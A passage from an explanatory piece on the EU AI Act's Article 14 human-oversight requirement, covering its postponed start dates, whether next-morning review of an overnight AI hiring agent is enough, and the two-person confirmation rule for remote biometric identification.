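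The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for the Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the National Law Review reports came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect.

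### Whether a review the next morning is enough

Article 14 leaves some room for later review. It requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use, but not that they watch every moment or approve every action. "In use" could mean the months during which a company relies on the system rather than each minute of a night. The article also mentions reversing an output, which can only happen afterwards.

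How much room Article 14 leaves for unattended runs probably depends on which of the agent's actions take effect before a person reviews them. Suppose an agent ranks job applications overnight and saves the list, and a recruiter reads both the applications and the ranking before any applicant receives an answer. The recruiter can still disregard or override everything the agent did. If the recruiter has the time and training to review the work properly, the arrangement seems compatible with Article 14, even though nobody monitored the run.

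Now suppose the agent sends the rejections itself at 3 a.m. and the recruiter reviews them at nine. The recruiter can withdraw a mistaken rejection, but the applicant may already have accepted another job. If a fault makes the agent reject everyone, nobody is there to notice and stop it. On a plain reading, review alone would not be enough. An alarm that wakes an employee with the power to stop the agent would come closer to meeting the requirement, but holding the rejections until morning would be simpler. Courts have not yet been able to rule on this, because the obligation doesn't apply before December 2027.

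If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a database, the article forbids the organisation using it to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so a later review is not enough. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.
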